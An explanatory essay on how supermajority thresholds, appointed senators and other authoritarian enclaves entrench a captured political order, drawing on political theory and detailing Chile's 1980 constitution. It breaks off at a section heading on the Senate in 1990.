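# Authoritarian enclaves: how supermajority rules protect a captured political order

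## What is an authoritarian enclave, and what does a supermajority rule do?

An authoritarian enclave is an institution or rule that an undemocratic regime leaves behind and that limits what later elected governments can do. Common examples are appointed seats in a legislature and a military budget that no minister can cut. Another is a supermajority threshold, which requires a set share of votes above one half, such as 4/7, 3/5 or 2/3, for the legislature to change a particular law or the constitution.

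Entrenchment means making a rule harder to repeal than an ordinary law. Almost every constitution entrenches something, often for good reasons. Entrenchment becomes a problem when the rules are written by a faction that has already captured the state, meaning that it controls the state's institutions and they serve the faction instead of checking it. Chile's military government, Hungary's Fidesz party and Thailand's generals all wrote protections for their own work into constitutions, and later elected majorities had to accept those protections or find a way around them. A supermajority rule proposed as a defence against AI-enabled capture (capture achieved or made durable through superior access to or control of advanced AI) has the same problem.

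### Enclaves, tutelary powers and reserved domains

The term "authoritarian enclave" comes from the Chilean sociologist Manuel Antonio Garretón. Lucca (2021), in *Manuel A. Garretón y la innovación conceptual de los enclaves*, dates its first worked-out form to 1988, the year General Augusto Pinochet lost a plebiscite on his rule. Garretón predicted then that Chile would have an incomplete transition to democracy within a few years, and that the unfinished part would persist as enclaves.

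Garretón's *Transición incompleta y régimen consolidado* later sorted the enclaves into three kinds: institutional enclaves (undemocratic elements in the constitution, organic laws and other legal norms), ethical-symbolic ones (the unresolved human rights crimes of the dictatorship) and enclaves made up of actors, such as a politically powerful army with civilian allies on the right. Supermajority rules belong to the institutional kind. Garretón complained that the majority behind Chile's first elected government after the dictatorship never became a majority inside the institutions, where a political minority kept a veto. He also observed that the undemocratic parts of the new system became established along with the democratic ones, so both the danger of a return to dictatorship and the chance of removing the enclaves faded.

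Lucca reports three conditions for an authoritarian enclave from the political scientist Peter Siavelis: an earlier regime created it, it is very hard to remove, and it defends the interests of those who gain from its survival. Plenty of harmless constitutional clauses meet the first two conditions, so the third does the most to distinguish enclaves from them.

The sociologist J. Samuel Valenzuela names four obstacles that stop a country that holds elections from being a consolidated democracy, in *Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings* (1990), a working paper that became a book chapter in 1992. The first is tutelary power, which is broad, ill-defined oversight of elected governments by unelected people. Portugal's military-dominated Council of the Revolution had this power formally, and an army that regards itself as the permanent guardian of the nation can have it without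 any legal text. The second, a reserved domain, is narrower. It takes a specific area of policy, such as military promotions or the defence budget, out of elected officials' control. The third is electoral rules designed to grossly underrepresent a large part of the public. The fourth is that coups remain a usable way of changing governments.

Democracies also take policy away from elected officials, so Valenzuela has to explain why the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, is not a reserved domain. He distinguishes the two by how they came about. Legitimate insulation is negotiated among leaders who represent some part of the political community, while a reserved domain is imposed by actors who answer to no electorate and can credibly threaten to bring the system down. This distinction is sensible but awkward for lawyers, because two clauses with identical wording can fall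 on opposite sides of it.

Valenzuela objected to Garretón's term "enclave" because an enclave is a territory cut off from its surroundings, whereas reserved domains are at the centre of politics after a transition. The objection is fair, though the word has stuck. His more important claim is that none of these arrangements could last in the long run without the threat of a coup. Voting thresholds seem to be the hardest case for that claim, because once legislators and courts accept a constitution as law, a bill that falls three votes short fails without any action by the military.

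### The arithmetic of a threshold

An amendment threshold is the share of votes needed to change the constitution. The difficulty of a change depends on both this share and the total to which it applies, which may be the votes cast, the members present, or all the members in office. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2005) points out in *Absolute Voting Rules* that a complete voting rule has to state both.

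In a chamber of 200 with a two-thirds rule, a bill needs 134 votes if the rule counts all members in office. If the rule counts only members present and 150 attend, the bill needs 100. When all members count, an absence has the same effect as a vote against, so defenders of an old law can stay at home and still block a change. But Vermeule (2007), in *Absolute Majority Rules*, favours counting all members for simple majority votes under plausible conditions, because it insures a majority against strategic behaviour by a minority. For instance, a small group might try to pass a measure in a nearly empty chamber.

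In general, a chamber of N members with a threshold q needs qN votes to pass a bill, rounded up to a whole number. The blocking minority, the smallest number of members who can prevent the threshold from being met, follows directly:

blocking minority = N − (qN rounded up) + 1

In a 200-member chamber with a two-thirds rule, change needs 134 votes, so 67 members can block it (200 − 134 + 1 = 67). They only have to withhold their support, and need not agree on a programme or an alternative bill. If q is the share of votes required, each blocking member offsets roughly q/(1 − q) supporters of change, which is two under a two-thirds rule and one and a half under a three-fifths rule.

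This is why a threshold favours whatever is already law. The standard formal statement is the mathematician Kenneth May's theorem that majority rule is the only method of group decision that satisfies four conditions. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* explains the two that matter here. Anonymity means the method treats every voter identically. Neutrality means it treats both outcomes identically, so if all the voters swapped sides, the result would swap too. Supermajority rules are anonymous but not neutral. In the chamber of 200, the old law survives a vote of 120 to 80 for repeal, and it would also survive if every vote were reversed.

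Supermajority rules formally count every vote equally, but this is a limited defense of them when everyone knows in advance which voters favor the existing law and so benefit from the threshold. The rules also don't require the existing law to have passed by a supermajority itself. A junta can issue a law by decree and then require a two-thirds vote to repeal it.

Appointed members raise the hurdle further. Montes and Vial (2005), in *The Constitution-Building Process in Chile*, count appointed senators among the strongest authoritarian enclaves, and a little algebra shows the reason. Let a chamber have E elected and A appointed members, and let all the appointed members vote against a bill. The elected members must then supply the full q(E + A) votes by themselves. The effective threshold is the share of elected members that this represents:

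effective threshold = q(E + A) / E

Suppose an assembly has 150 elected members and 30 appointed by the departing regime, and amending the constitution requires three fifths of all members in office, or 108 votes out of 180. If the appointed bloc is opposed, all 108 votes must come from the elected members, which is 72 per cent of them. Without the appointed members, an amendment would need 90 votes, and opponents would need 61 elected members to block it. With the appointed bloc on their side, opponents need only 43, so a party with just under 29 per cent of the elected seats can veto any amendment.

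The same assembly looks like this under other thresholds, with the appointed members always voting against:

| Threshold (of 180 members) | Votes needed | As a share of the 150 elected members | Elected members needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 91 | 60.7% | 60 |
| 4/7 | 103 | 68.7% | 48 |
| 3/5 | 108 | 72.0% | 43 |
| 2/3 | 120 | 80.0% | 31 |

Even an ordinary bill now needs a supermajority of the elected members, although the constitution does not require one. With enough appointees, the share of elected members needed passes 100 per cent, so they cannot win even if they are unanimous. Under a two-thirds rule, this happens once appointed members number more than half the elected ones, here 76 or more.

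The formula describes the worst case, in which all thirty appointees oppose the amendment. If ten of them supported it, its sponsors would need 98 elected members, or about 65 per cent. An electoral law that gives the old regime's allies more seats than their support warrants can also increase the share of the popular vote that the sponsors need to win those seats.

### The case for supermajorities, and the case against

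None of this shows that thresholds are a bad idea. In *Counting the Many*, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg sets out the usual defence before attacking it. People build businesses and lives on the assumption that the law will not change whenever a few seats do, and politicians can deal with ordinary disputes only if they are not constantly fighting over the basic rules as well. A threshold that leaves a government twenty votes short also forces it to bargain, whereas a bare majority has no reason to consult anyone else. Finally, minorities need protection. In November 2008 California's voters approved Proposition 8, which ended same-sex marriage in the state less than six months after its supreme court had recognised the right. The measure passed with 52.3 per cent of the vote, so a three-fifths requirement would have stopped it.

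The case for supermajority rules is strongest when a majority wants to change the conditions under which it could lose. In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, the political scientists Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) severely criticize most limits on majorities, but they insist that individual liberties and the democratic process itself must stay beyond a temporary majority's reach. They cite Israel, which has no written constitution and where the government tried in 2023 to curtail judicial independence with a simple parliamentary majority. For such matters they recommend relatively high barriers, such as approval by two thirds of a two-chamber legislature or by two successive parliaments, with courts to enforce them.

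A supermajority threshold restrains narrow majorities but does little against a landslide, as one of their own examples shows. In 1946, Juan Perón's party won 109 of the 158 seats in Argentina's Congress, more than the 106 needed for a two-thirds majority. The new majority impeached three of the five Supreme Court justices and made disrespect for the government a crime.

Barry Weingast offers a more pragmatic defence. He argues that unrestrained majorities raise the stakes of politics until powerful minorities, fearing for their property, prefer to destroy democracy, so even objectionable guarantees to these minorities may be worth accepting. Levitsky and Ziblatt agree that such guarantees can help a dictatorship give up power, but doubt that democracies need them permanently. Opponents of widening the franchise in Britain in 1867 and of curbing the House of Lords in 1911 also predicted that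 the country's institutions would be ruined.

The plain objection to all this is that a supermajority rule lets the smaller side win. In 2005 British Columbia held a referendum on a new electoral system that a citizens' assembly had designed after months of hearings and deliberation. The proposal won 57.7 per cent of the vote and a majority in 77 of 79 districts. But the government had required 60 per cent, so the province kept the existing system, which 42.3 per cent of voters had supported. Schwartzberg considers such results an affront to the equal respect that democracies owe to each citizen's judgment. She adds that a threshold cannot ensure that the minority it empowers is a vulnerable one. Southern senators, for example, used the filibuster, which lets a minority in the US Senate prevent a vote, against civil rights legislation.

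The political scientist Anthony McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, goes further and denies that thresholds protect the weakest at all. He argues that majority rule best protects the worst-off minority because it makes unfavourable outcomes easiest to overturn. Suppose three parties hold 90, 70 and 40 seats in the chamber of 200. Under majority rule any two of them can pass a law, so the larger parties have a reason to seek the smallest party's support. If the threshold rises to two thirds, or 134 votes, only the two larger parties can reach it together. The party of 40 can't give either of them the votes it needs, nor can it block a law by itself, and any law they have already passed against it stays in force unless both agree to change it.

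The law professor Eric Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many*, thinks critics of supermajority rules prove less than they claim. Schwartzberg concedes that the law should favour the status quo to some degree, so that people can plan. Her own remedy would also do this, by requiring an amendment to win majority votes in the legislature at separate times and then be ratified. She also told the student outlet CMC Forum that she is sure supermajority rules have blocked amendments she would have been very sorry to see enacted. Posner is right that both designs favour existing law, but a supermajority rule favours it more, because it lets a united minority block change indefinitely, while a requirement to vote twice only delays a united majority.

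Levitsky and Ziblatt offer the most usable compromise, which is to set high barriers to changing basic rights and the democratic process, but let simple majorities choose governments and pass ordinary laws. This rules out many bad thresholds, such as one that protects a pension scheme or a tax rate. It helps less with electoral laws and the rules for appointing judges, which are part of the democratic process but are also what a faction determined to stay in power has most reason to rewrite. A two-thirds requirement that stops a temporary majority from rigging a fair electoral law also stops a later majority from repairing a rigged one.

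## Why do rulers entrench their rules before they lose power?

A government that controls the legislature gains little from a supermajority threshold, because it can already pass and keep the laws it wants. The threshold becomes useful when the government loses control. Until then it mostly gets in the way, so a government that expects to stay in office for decades has little reason to adopt one. Scholars have three main explanations for why rulers adopt one anyway. All three assume self-interest, but they differ on whose interest it is and what the rulers fear.

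### Insurance for future losers

The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg developed the insurance theory to explain why politicians create courts that can overrule them. In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), which covers Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia, he starts with people who write a constitution without knowing who will govern under it. A strong court restrains a party in government but protects it in opposition, so a party that may well lose the next election will accept the restraint.

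Let p be the party's chance of losing, c the harm from being restrained by the court while it governs, and b the benefit of the court's protection while it is out of office. The court is worth having if pb > (1 − p)c, or equivalently if p > c/(b + c). A party certain to win will therefore not want a court, but if being at an opponent's mercy is three times as bad as being restrained, a party will want one once its chance of losing exceeds one in four.

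In theory, courts should be stronger where the drafters are less sure of keeping power. In *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, Ginsburg tested this on Eastern Europe by regressing features of court design on the strength of the largest party in the legislature. He found independent and powerful courts where politics was divided or deadlocked. This fits the theory, but party strength is a rough proxy for fear of losing power, and deadlocked parties might also leave a court alone because they cannot agree on how to weaken it.

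The theory only partly applies to supermajority thresholds. An independent court can protect whichever party is out of office, whereas a threshold protects a particular text. A two-thirds rule insures all the rival parties if they wrote the text together, but if one party wrote it alone, the rule insures that party's laws and gives its opponents nothing comparable. Courts can also be one-sided. Ginsburg's *Courts and New Democracies* lists guaranteeing the interests of departing autocrats among the more common roles of courts in democratization.

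*Judges and Politicians*, a chapter on the origins of judicial independence, makes a stronger argument against the insurance theory. It predicts that political competition reduces the independence of courts in regimes that are neither settled democracies nor settled autocracies, because weak incumbents need obedient judges more than strong ones do. A ruler who can still use the courts to win the next election has less reason to insure against losing it. The insurance theory therefore best explains the behavior of rulers who have already accepted that they may lose power.

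### Established elites under threat

The political scientist Ran Hirschl takes a less charitable view of the same courts. His theory of hegemonic preservation, published as a book in 2004, draws on Canada, New Zealand, Israel and South Africa. In *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism*, he attributes the spread of constitutional rights and strong courts to a coalition of influential economic interests, leading judges, and long-dominant political elites who now feel threatened, rather than to a genuine commitment to democracy or universal rights. The politicians move decisions from a legislature they may lose to courts they expect to agree with them.

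Hirschl expects threatened elites to transfer power to judges under two conditions. The public must regard the judges as impartial, or the transfer will look like a power grab, and the judges must be likely to rule broadly as the elites would wish. Ginsburg differs on the second condition, because he thinks a party seeking insurance against losing power wants judges who will protect any loser. If he is right, each party should have won some cases in opposition after power has changed hands a few times, whereas if Hirschl is right, the same social groups should keep winning whichever party governs.

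### Constitutions written on the way out

In *Gaming Democracy*, the political scientists Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo (2014) deal most directly with departing dictatorships. They point out that dictators seize property, and that wealthy people under a dictatorship lack reliable institutions to protect them. Many theories hold that the rich resist democracy because poor voters will tax them, but these elites may prefer it if they can first put obstacles in the way of redistribution.

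The outgoing regime has large advantages in writing these rules because it controls the state and the security forces, and often decides when a constitutional assembly meets, who sits in it and how it votes. After Tunisia's 2011 uprising, according to *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2018), old-regime figures secured a proportional electoral system that helped small parties, many of them remnants of the old ruling party, and a supermajority requirement inside the constituent assembly. The opposition then lacked the votes to ban former ruling-party elites from politics.

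Their book sorts the devices into six groups: favourable electoral rules, military autonomy, restrictions on the opposition, immunity from prosecution, protection of property, and obstacles to constitutional change. Supermajority thresholds are in the last group, along with federalism and second chambers, and mainly serve to keep the other five in place. Before it lost the November 2015 election, Myanmar's army gave itself 25 per cent of the seats in parliament, exactly the share needed to block constitutional reform.

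Many outgoing elites rely on money and connections instead of entrenched rules, but this informal power tends to fade as generals retire and new voters forget what the old regime's symbols meant. Albertus and Menaldo argue that elites want legal protections to replace it. In their view, the constitution also helps the old elites coordinate, because if a government attacks a clause that protects them, they all know to act together, perhaps through a coup. This partly supports Valenzuela's claim that the threat of a coup backs such arrangements, even where nobody mentions it.

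| | Insurance | Hegemonic preservation | Elite-biased constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| When rulers entrench | When they may lose the next election | When rising groups threaten an established elite | Before the first free election |
| What they write | An independent court open to any loser | Constitutional rights, enforced by sympathetic judges | A package of privileges that is hard to amend |
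| Who gains | Whichever party is out of office | Political, economic and judicial elites | Outgoing rulers and their economic allies |
| What would count against it | Parties sure of re-election creating strong courts | Empowered courts regularly ruling against the elite | Inherited constitutions making no difference to policy |

Timing alone rarely distinguishes between the three theories. South Africa's National Party knew it would lose an election in which the black majority could vote, so every theory in the table predicts that it would seek protection before 1994. It obtained five years of shared government, and minority groups gained a veto in local government over policies that affected them. These terms protected particular people more than losers in general, which favours the theories of Hirschl and of Albertus and Menaldo over Ginsburg's insurance theory. The insurance theory does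 better at explaining constitutions that several parties negotiate when there is no clear favourite.

### The cross-national evidence

The broadest data support the claim that departing dictatorships shape later democracies. In their book, Albertus and Menaldo identify 122 transitions to democracy from 1800 onwards, excluding countries that were democratic from their founding or changed regime under foreign occupation. They count a country as democratic if it elects its executive and legislature, has more than one party, and sometimes votes the governing party out. Eighty of the 122, or 66 per cent, inherited a constitution from a dictatorship. The share rose from about 55 per cent (18 of 33) before 1950 to about 70 per cent afterwards. Twenty-six of the eighty later annulled the inherited constitution under democracy.

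Albertus and Menaldo code a constitution as autocratic if it was drafted and adopted in years of entirely authoritarian rule. If a country adopts a new one in its first calendar year of democracy, they count it as democratic, even if the old regime helped to write it. Portugal's 1976 constitution is therefore democratic in their data, although it kept the military-led Council of the Revolution, Valenzuela's example of formal tutelary power. They argue that this cautious coding makes an effect harder to find.

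It also means that the variable records when a constitution was written, which is an imperfect guide to its content. Albertus and Menaldo concede that dictators had not heavily rigged some of the inherited constitutions, such as those of Poland in 1989 and Romania in 1990. They record supermajority amendment rules in roughly thirty of the inherited texts, including Chile's, though a blank in their table can mean missing data. But many constitutions written by democrats also have such rules, so the count does not show that these rules distinguish constitutions written under dictatorship.

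Albertus and Menaldo's 2014 article studies the consequences using a global panel of countries from 1972 to 2008 and three measures of redistribution. They find that democracy goes with more redistribution only if elites were politically weak during the transition, for example because of revolutionary pressure. Redistribution is also greater where the new democracy avoids a constitution written by the outgoing elites. The results hold for all three measures and when they use instrumental variables, a technique that tries to isolate variation in constitutions that other causes of redistribution do not explain.

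The book also examines other outcomes, including political participation and the fate of former dictators. Elite-biased democracies score poorly on how widely they include citizens in politics, but quite well on checks on the executive. The book also compares the 149 leaders who held power within a year of a transition. Those who left a constitution behind had ruled for 1,777 days on average, about 24 per cent longer than the others, who averaged 1,431. This suggests that better-established rulers bargain better.

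That difference is also the main reason for caution about cause and effect. A regime strong enough to impose a constitution probably also has friends in business, the army and the press who would resist redistribution under any constitution. Instrumental variables solve this problem only if the chosen instrument affects redistribution through the constitution alone, which is hard to ensure when the same elites own the land and the newspapers. The eighty cases also aren't fully independent, since Argentina and Peru supply five each.

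The safest reading is that inherited constitutions are associated with weak redistribution and plausibly contribute to it. Studies of amendment difficulty offer more direct evidence on how much of that contribution comes from supermajority thresholds. The constitutional data end in 2006, before Hungary and Thailand adopted their current constitutions.

### When a voting rule protects itself

A departing faction also needs its rule to survive the procedure for changing it. The economists Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a voting rule self-stable if a society that uses it would not vote to replace it. Formally, a rule that requires s votes for a change is self-stable if, for every alternative quota, fewer than s voters prefer that quota to s.

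In Barberà and Jackson's model, voters choose the quota before they know which proposals will come up. Each voter knows only how likely he or she is to favour change. In one example with ten voters, six are reformers who each favour change with probability 0.99, and four are cautious voters who each favour it with probability 0.01.

The reformers like a quota of four best. If exactly three people support a proposal, they are almost certainly all reformers, but a given reformer still has slightly less than an even chance of being one of them, so she would rather see the proposal fail. With four supporters her chance is nearly two thirds, and she would rather see it pass. For the cautious voters the same reasoning gives a quota of eight, because only then is each of them at least as likely as not to be among the supporters. Each possible quota then fares as follows when the voters use it to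 decide on its own replacement:

| Votes needed for change | Who wants another quota | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | All ten prefer 4 | Replaced |
| 4 | The four cautious voters want a higher one, and four votes are enough | Replaced |
| 5 or 6 | The six reformers want 4, and six votes are enough | Replaced |
| 7 | Six want a lower one and four want 8, but neither group has seven votes | Survives |
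| 8 | Six want a lower one, but they need eight votes | Survives |
| 9 or 10 | All ten prefer 8 | Replaced |

The minority's favourite quota survives instead of the majority's, so self-stability is not evidence of fairness, and Barberà and Jackson do not claim that it is. Their model also does not explain which of several stable rules a society will end up with. In a captured state, it is often the one the outgoing regime wrote down first.

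A constitution can also set one quota for ordinary laws and another for changing that quota. In the ten-voter society, a simple majority rule of six votes lasts if changing it takes seven votes, but not if it takes only six, because the reformers would then lower it. The common combination of majority rule for laws and two thirds for amendments does not always last. With eleven reformers and five cautious voters, an amendment needs eleven of the sixteen votes, which the reformers have.

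A supermajority rule is vulnerable when the quota for changing it is too low. Until 2000, school bonds in California needed two thirds of the vote, but a ballot measure could change that requirement by a simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55 per cent, with 53.4 per cent of voters in favour.

The model assumes equal votes and a fixed population, so it leaves out appointed senators. It also assumes that people are unsure how they will vote later, but a departing junta usually knows which laws it wants to keep. Barberà and Jackson show that once people know which side they are on, they will not change the voting rule in a way that alters the result. For example, six supporters of a bill that needs seven votes would want to lower the quota to six, but changing the quota also takes seven votes.

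### Entrenchment by elected governments, and without thresholds

Elected governments also entrench themselves, as outgoing dictators do. In *Abusive Constitutionalism* (2013), the legal scholar David Landau uses the title term to mean amending or replacing a constitution to make a country less democratic. He discusses Hungary and Venezuela, where elected governments did this by formally legal means. Albertus and Menaldo's coding would miss such cases because it treats a constitution adopted under an elected government as democratic.

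Constitutional defences against this include bans on antidemocratic parties and doctrines that let judges strike down constitutional amendments, but Landau considers them hard to use or easy for would-be authoritarians to avoid. If a court can strike down an amendment, a faction may write a new constitution or appoint new judges instead. *Abusive Judicial Review* (Landau and Dixon, 2020) documents courts that have upheld antidemocratic laws, banned opposition parties and abolished presidential term limits. This is a serious problem for the insurance theory, because a party that loses an election needs a court that its opponents have not captured.

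Rulers can also entrench themselves without supermajority thresholds. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, distinguish formal entrenchment, which works through the rules for elections, legislation and constitutional amendment, from functional entrenchment, which works through ordinary policy. For example, a government can pass laws that strengthen its allies, weaken its opponents, or change who belongs to the political community.

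Levinson and Sachs pair formal devices, such as poll taxes and whites-only primaries, with policies that can have similar effects, such as labour law. A law that weakens unions also weakens the party that unions support, and white conservatives in the American South used restrictive labour laws in this way in the 1940s. A government can also change the electorate by redrawing districts or admitting new states, and by restricting the right to vote or restricting immigration.

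Public law condemns the formal devices much more readily than the functional ones, and Levinson and Sachs ask whether it should. Functional devices are hard to condemn as a class because nearly every successful policy creates supporters who will later defend it. A pension scheme does this, and few people would call it a threat to democracy. Policies that make it harder for opponents to organise, vote or be heard are more worrying. A new majority with enough seats can repeal a two-thirds rule quickly, but it may need years to rebuild unions or newspapers that its predecessor ruined.

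## How did Chile's 1980 constitution protect the outgoing regime?

Chile's armed forces overthrew the elected socialist president, Salvador Allende, on 11 September 1973, and General Augusto Pinochet did not hand over the presidency until March 1990. He left behind a constitution under which the losers of the first free election could block changes to the most important political laws. This veto came from several devices that together protected the old order far more than any one would have alone: voting thresholds, appointed senators, an electoral law that helped the runner-up, a constitutional court, and a security council that included the military commanders.

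### Drafting and approval

The junta consisted of the heads of the army, navy, air force and national police. Within days of the coup, it appointed a drafting commission of eight lawyers under Enrique Ortúzar, a former justice minister. The commission worked in private for five years. According to *La Constitución chilena de 1980* (Jouineau 2001), it held 417 sessions, and its two Christian Democrats left in 1976, partly in protest at the dissolution of political parties.

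The draft then went to the State Council, an advisory body of 18 people, nearly all of them Pinochet's appointees, and finally to the junta, which spent a month on it. In August 1980 Pinochet announced a plebiscite for 11 September, the seventh anniversary of the coup. According to Montes and Vial, parties were illegal, the government censored the press, and its own appointees ran the polling stations and counted the votes. There was no electoral register, so nobody could tell how many votes to expect from each polling station. Under these conditions, the official result of 67 per cent in favour and 30 per cent against is poor evidence of what Chileans wanted.

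Jaime Guzmán, the commission member who most influenced the regime's political thinking, explained the constitution's purpose in 1979. He argued that it was better to create a reality that would constrain whoever governed than to govern by doing what one's adversaries wanted (reprinted in Fernández Cañueto 2021, *Chile*). If the adversaries later came to power, they would have to act much as his own side would have wished. He compared this to a playing field that leaves the players very few moves.

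Guzmán was thus planning for his side to keep its policies, above all the protection of private property, even if it lost office. The regime called the result a "protected democracy". Fernández Cañueto prefers "limited democracy", because he thinks the text did more to narrow the policies voters could choose than to defend democracy against its enemies. That seems right for most of the devices below, which applied to moderate reformers as much as to revolutionaries.

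### Two constitutions in one

The constitution's transitional articles, which applied from March 1981, kept Pinochet as president, left the power to make laws and amend the constitution with the junta, and allowed the government to detain people without trial. The permanent articles on Congress did not take full effect until March 1990, so the supermajority thresholds would restrain only the regime's successors.

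The transitional articles also required the junta to name a candidate in 1988 for another eight-year presidential term and submit that choice to a plebiscite. Pinochet had wanted sixteen years without a plebiscite. Montes and Vial report that he and his advisers never believed they would lose, but on 5 October 1988 he won only 43 per cent, against 55 per cent for "No". Under the constitution's rules, his defeat led to competitive elections in December 1989.

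The Constitutional Tribunal, which began work in 1981 with members all chosen by the regime, helped to make the plebiscite fair. The junta planned to hold the vote without an independent electoral tribunal, which the transitional text required only for the later parliamentary elections. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the electoral tribunal had to be working in time for the plebiscite as well. The regime's appointees evidently did not always obey it, so the number of seats they held in other institutions may overstate its control.

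In the seventeen months Pinochet still had in office after his defeat, his government negotiated changes to the constitution with the Concertación, a coalition of seventeen centre and left parties. The coalition wanted a fully elected Congress, an easier amendment procedure, more civilians on the National Security Council and an end to the ban on Marxist parties. In April 1989 its experts and those of National Renovation, the more moderate of the two main right-wing parties, jointly proposed abolishing the appointed senators. The government refused, and the eventual compromise kept all nine but raised the number of elected senators from 26 to 38. Voters approved the package in July with 85 per cent of the vote.

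The Concertación accepted this partly out of fear, because Pinochet still commanded the army. Its other reason was tactical, since the original amendment rules were so demanding that a future Concertación government might never get as much through Congress as it could get from the junta immediately.

### The parts and how they fitted together

Chile's 1980 constitution reserved certain subjects for organic constitutional laws, which long required more than an ordinary majority. The original text, as the Ministerio del Interior reproduces it, required three fifths of the deputies and senators in office to pass, change or repeal one. The subjects included elections, the courts, the Constitutional Tribunal, the comptroller general (who checks the legality of government decrees), the Central Bank and the internal workings of Congress. The 1989 reform lowered the threshold to four sevenths.

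The three-fifths threshold for organic laws made the first law on a subject as hard to pass as any later repeal. Verdugo Ramírez (2009), in *Regla de mayoría y democracia*, describes how Guzmán, Ortúzar and two colleagues worried in 1978 that Congress might never reach three fifths, leaving gaps in the constitution. They therefore assumed that the junta would enact all the organic laws itself, but it did not complete them all.

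Every organic bill also had to go to the Constitutional Tribunal before it became law. The chamber where the bill began had five days to send it. There was no appeal, and any provision the Tribunal found unconstitutional could not become law. For other bills and for constitutional amendments, a quarter of the members of either chamber could demand a ruling, which the Tribunal had to give within ten days, or twenty in serious cases. The Tribunal could also overrule Congress on whether a provision was organic, and so on whether it needed four sevenths or a plain majority.

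The National Security Council gave the commanders a formal role in civilian government. It originally had seven voting members: the president, the heads of the Senate and the Supreme Court, and the four commanders. The 1989 reform added the comptroller general, giving the Council four civilians and four officers. A president needed the Council's agreement to dismiss a commander-in-chief. This required five of the eight votes, so at least one commander had to vote to remove a colleague. Montes and Vial conclude that the commanders were practically impossible to remove.

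These bodies also chose one another's members:

| Body | Who chose the members | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Council | Eight office-holders, four of them military commanders | Refuse the dismissal of a commander |
| Appointed senators (9) | National Security Council 4, Supreme Court 3, president 2 | Vote on every bill and amendment |
| Constitutional Tribunal (7) | Supreme Court 3, National Security Council 2, president 1, Senate 1 | Strike down bills before they became law |
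| Supreme Court | The president, from lists of five that the court itself drew up | Choose senators and Tribunal members |

A new president could name only one of the Constitutional Tribunal's seven members, and could appoint Supreme Court justices only from candidates the court had proposed. The timing of the Senate appointments mattered even more. The constitution scheduled them once every eight years, in the fifteen days after a senatorial election. The first round fell in December 1989, when Pinochet was still president, and the next was not due until the end of 1997. Patricio Aylwin, who won the presidency for the Concertación with 55.5 per cent of the vote, would therefore serve his whole term without naming a senator. Former presidents received a Senate seat for life only if they had governed for six consecutive years, so Pinochet qualified but Aylwin, with a four-year term, could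 not.

The four military senators had to be former heads of the army, navy, air force and national police. The other appointees had to come from a similarly small pool that included former Supreme Court judges and former ministers. After sixteen years of dictatorship, most people with such careers had made them under Pinochet.

### An electoral law for the second-largest group

In both chambers, each district elected two members. Parties ran in lists of two candidates, and the leading list won both seats only if it had more than twice the votes of the next list. Otherwise the top two lists won one each. In a contest between two lists, the smaller one could therefore win half the seats with just over a third of the vote.

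The most famous result came in western Santiago in 1989. Ricardo Lagos, a leading socialist and later president, won about 31 per cent of the vote but lost to Guzmán, who had helped to write the constitution and won about 17 per cent. Lagos and his running mate together won far more votes than the right's two candidates, but not twice as many, so the second seat went to Guzmán.

The system also put anyone outside the two main blocs at a disadvantage. *Chile. Tendencias políticas y resultados electorales* describes how it forced parties into one large coalition of the right and one of the centre-left. The Christian Democrats kept the Communists out of the centre-left coalition, so the Communists had to run on a separate list. In the Senate, district boundaries skewed the results further. Greater Santiago and the surrounding area had roughly 40 per cent of the population, but under the constitution's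 original text this region elected two senators, as many as a southern region that still had only about 120,000 people in 2002.

The Concertación still won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats under the two-seat rule, or 58 per cent, slightly more than Aylwin's share of the presidential vote. But the rule made it very difficult to turn a comfortable majority into the supermajority that the thresholds required.

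### Amending the constitution

A majority of the members of both chambers could amend the 1925 constitution. The 1980 text required three fifths, and two thirds for some chapters, mainly those on presidential powers. For the chapters on basic principles, the Constitutional Tribunal, the armed forces and the National Security Council, it also required the approval of two successive Congresses.

But the drafters had not applied the two-Congress requirement to the chapter on amendment itself, so a large enough majority could have simplified the procedure first and then used the simpler version to amend everything else. California's old school-bond rule had the same weakness. Montes and Vial report that the gap came to light during the 1989 negotiations. The reform added the amendment chapter to those that needed a two-thirds vote and, in exchange, dropped the requirement for a second Congress's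 approval. The three-fifths and two-thirds thresholds then stood until August 2022, when *Modifica quórums de reforma de la Constitución Política de la República* (Diario Oficial, 2022) changed them.

The government agreed to the package on condition that the military's rules on officers' promotions and careers would have the rank of an organic law, so that changing them would take four sevenths of each chamber.

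### Laws from the last months

After losing the plebiscite, the junta knew that it had until March 1990 to pass organic laws without a Congress. Five of the most important ones date from the last six months:

| Organic law | Published | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Central Bank | October 1989 | Independent board with ten-year terms |
| Congress | February 1990 | Rules on procedure and committees for the incoming legislature |
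| Armed forces | February 1990 | Promotions, retirement and a minimum budget tied to 1989 spending |
| National police | March 1990 | Careers and command |
| Education | 10 March 1990 | Recognition of schools and universities, and control of the curriculum |

Some of these laws are easier to defend than others. Many democracies give their central bank an independent board, and an elected Congress needs some rules for its first day. The armed forces law is much harder to defend because it protected the budget of the organisation making it.

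The education law shows how the system worked. The constitution required an organic law on education, although Verdugo Ramírez, who defends the supermajority thresholds, concedes that it is debatable whether education belongs among the basic institutions of the political system. The outgoing government published the law one day before Aylwin took office. It set the minimum content of primary and secondary schooling and light conditions for the official recognition of schools. For instance, the owner of a private school needed only a secondary-school diploma.

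The law also created a higher council of education, which supervised new private universities. An elected education minister needed the council's approval for the national curriculum. The commanders of the armed forces and police jointly chose one of the council's members, and the Supreme Court chose another.

A government that wanted to change the rules on who could run a school needed the votes of four sevenths of the deputies and four sevenths of the senators, and then the approval of the Constitutional Tribunal. The new government could still raise school spending through the ordinary budget, but Congress did not replace the law containing those rules until 2009.

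### The Senate in 1990

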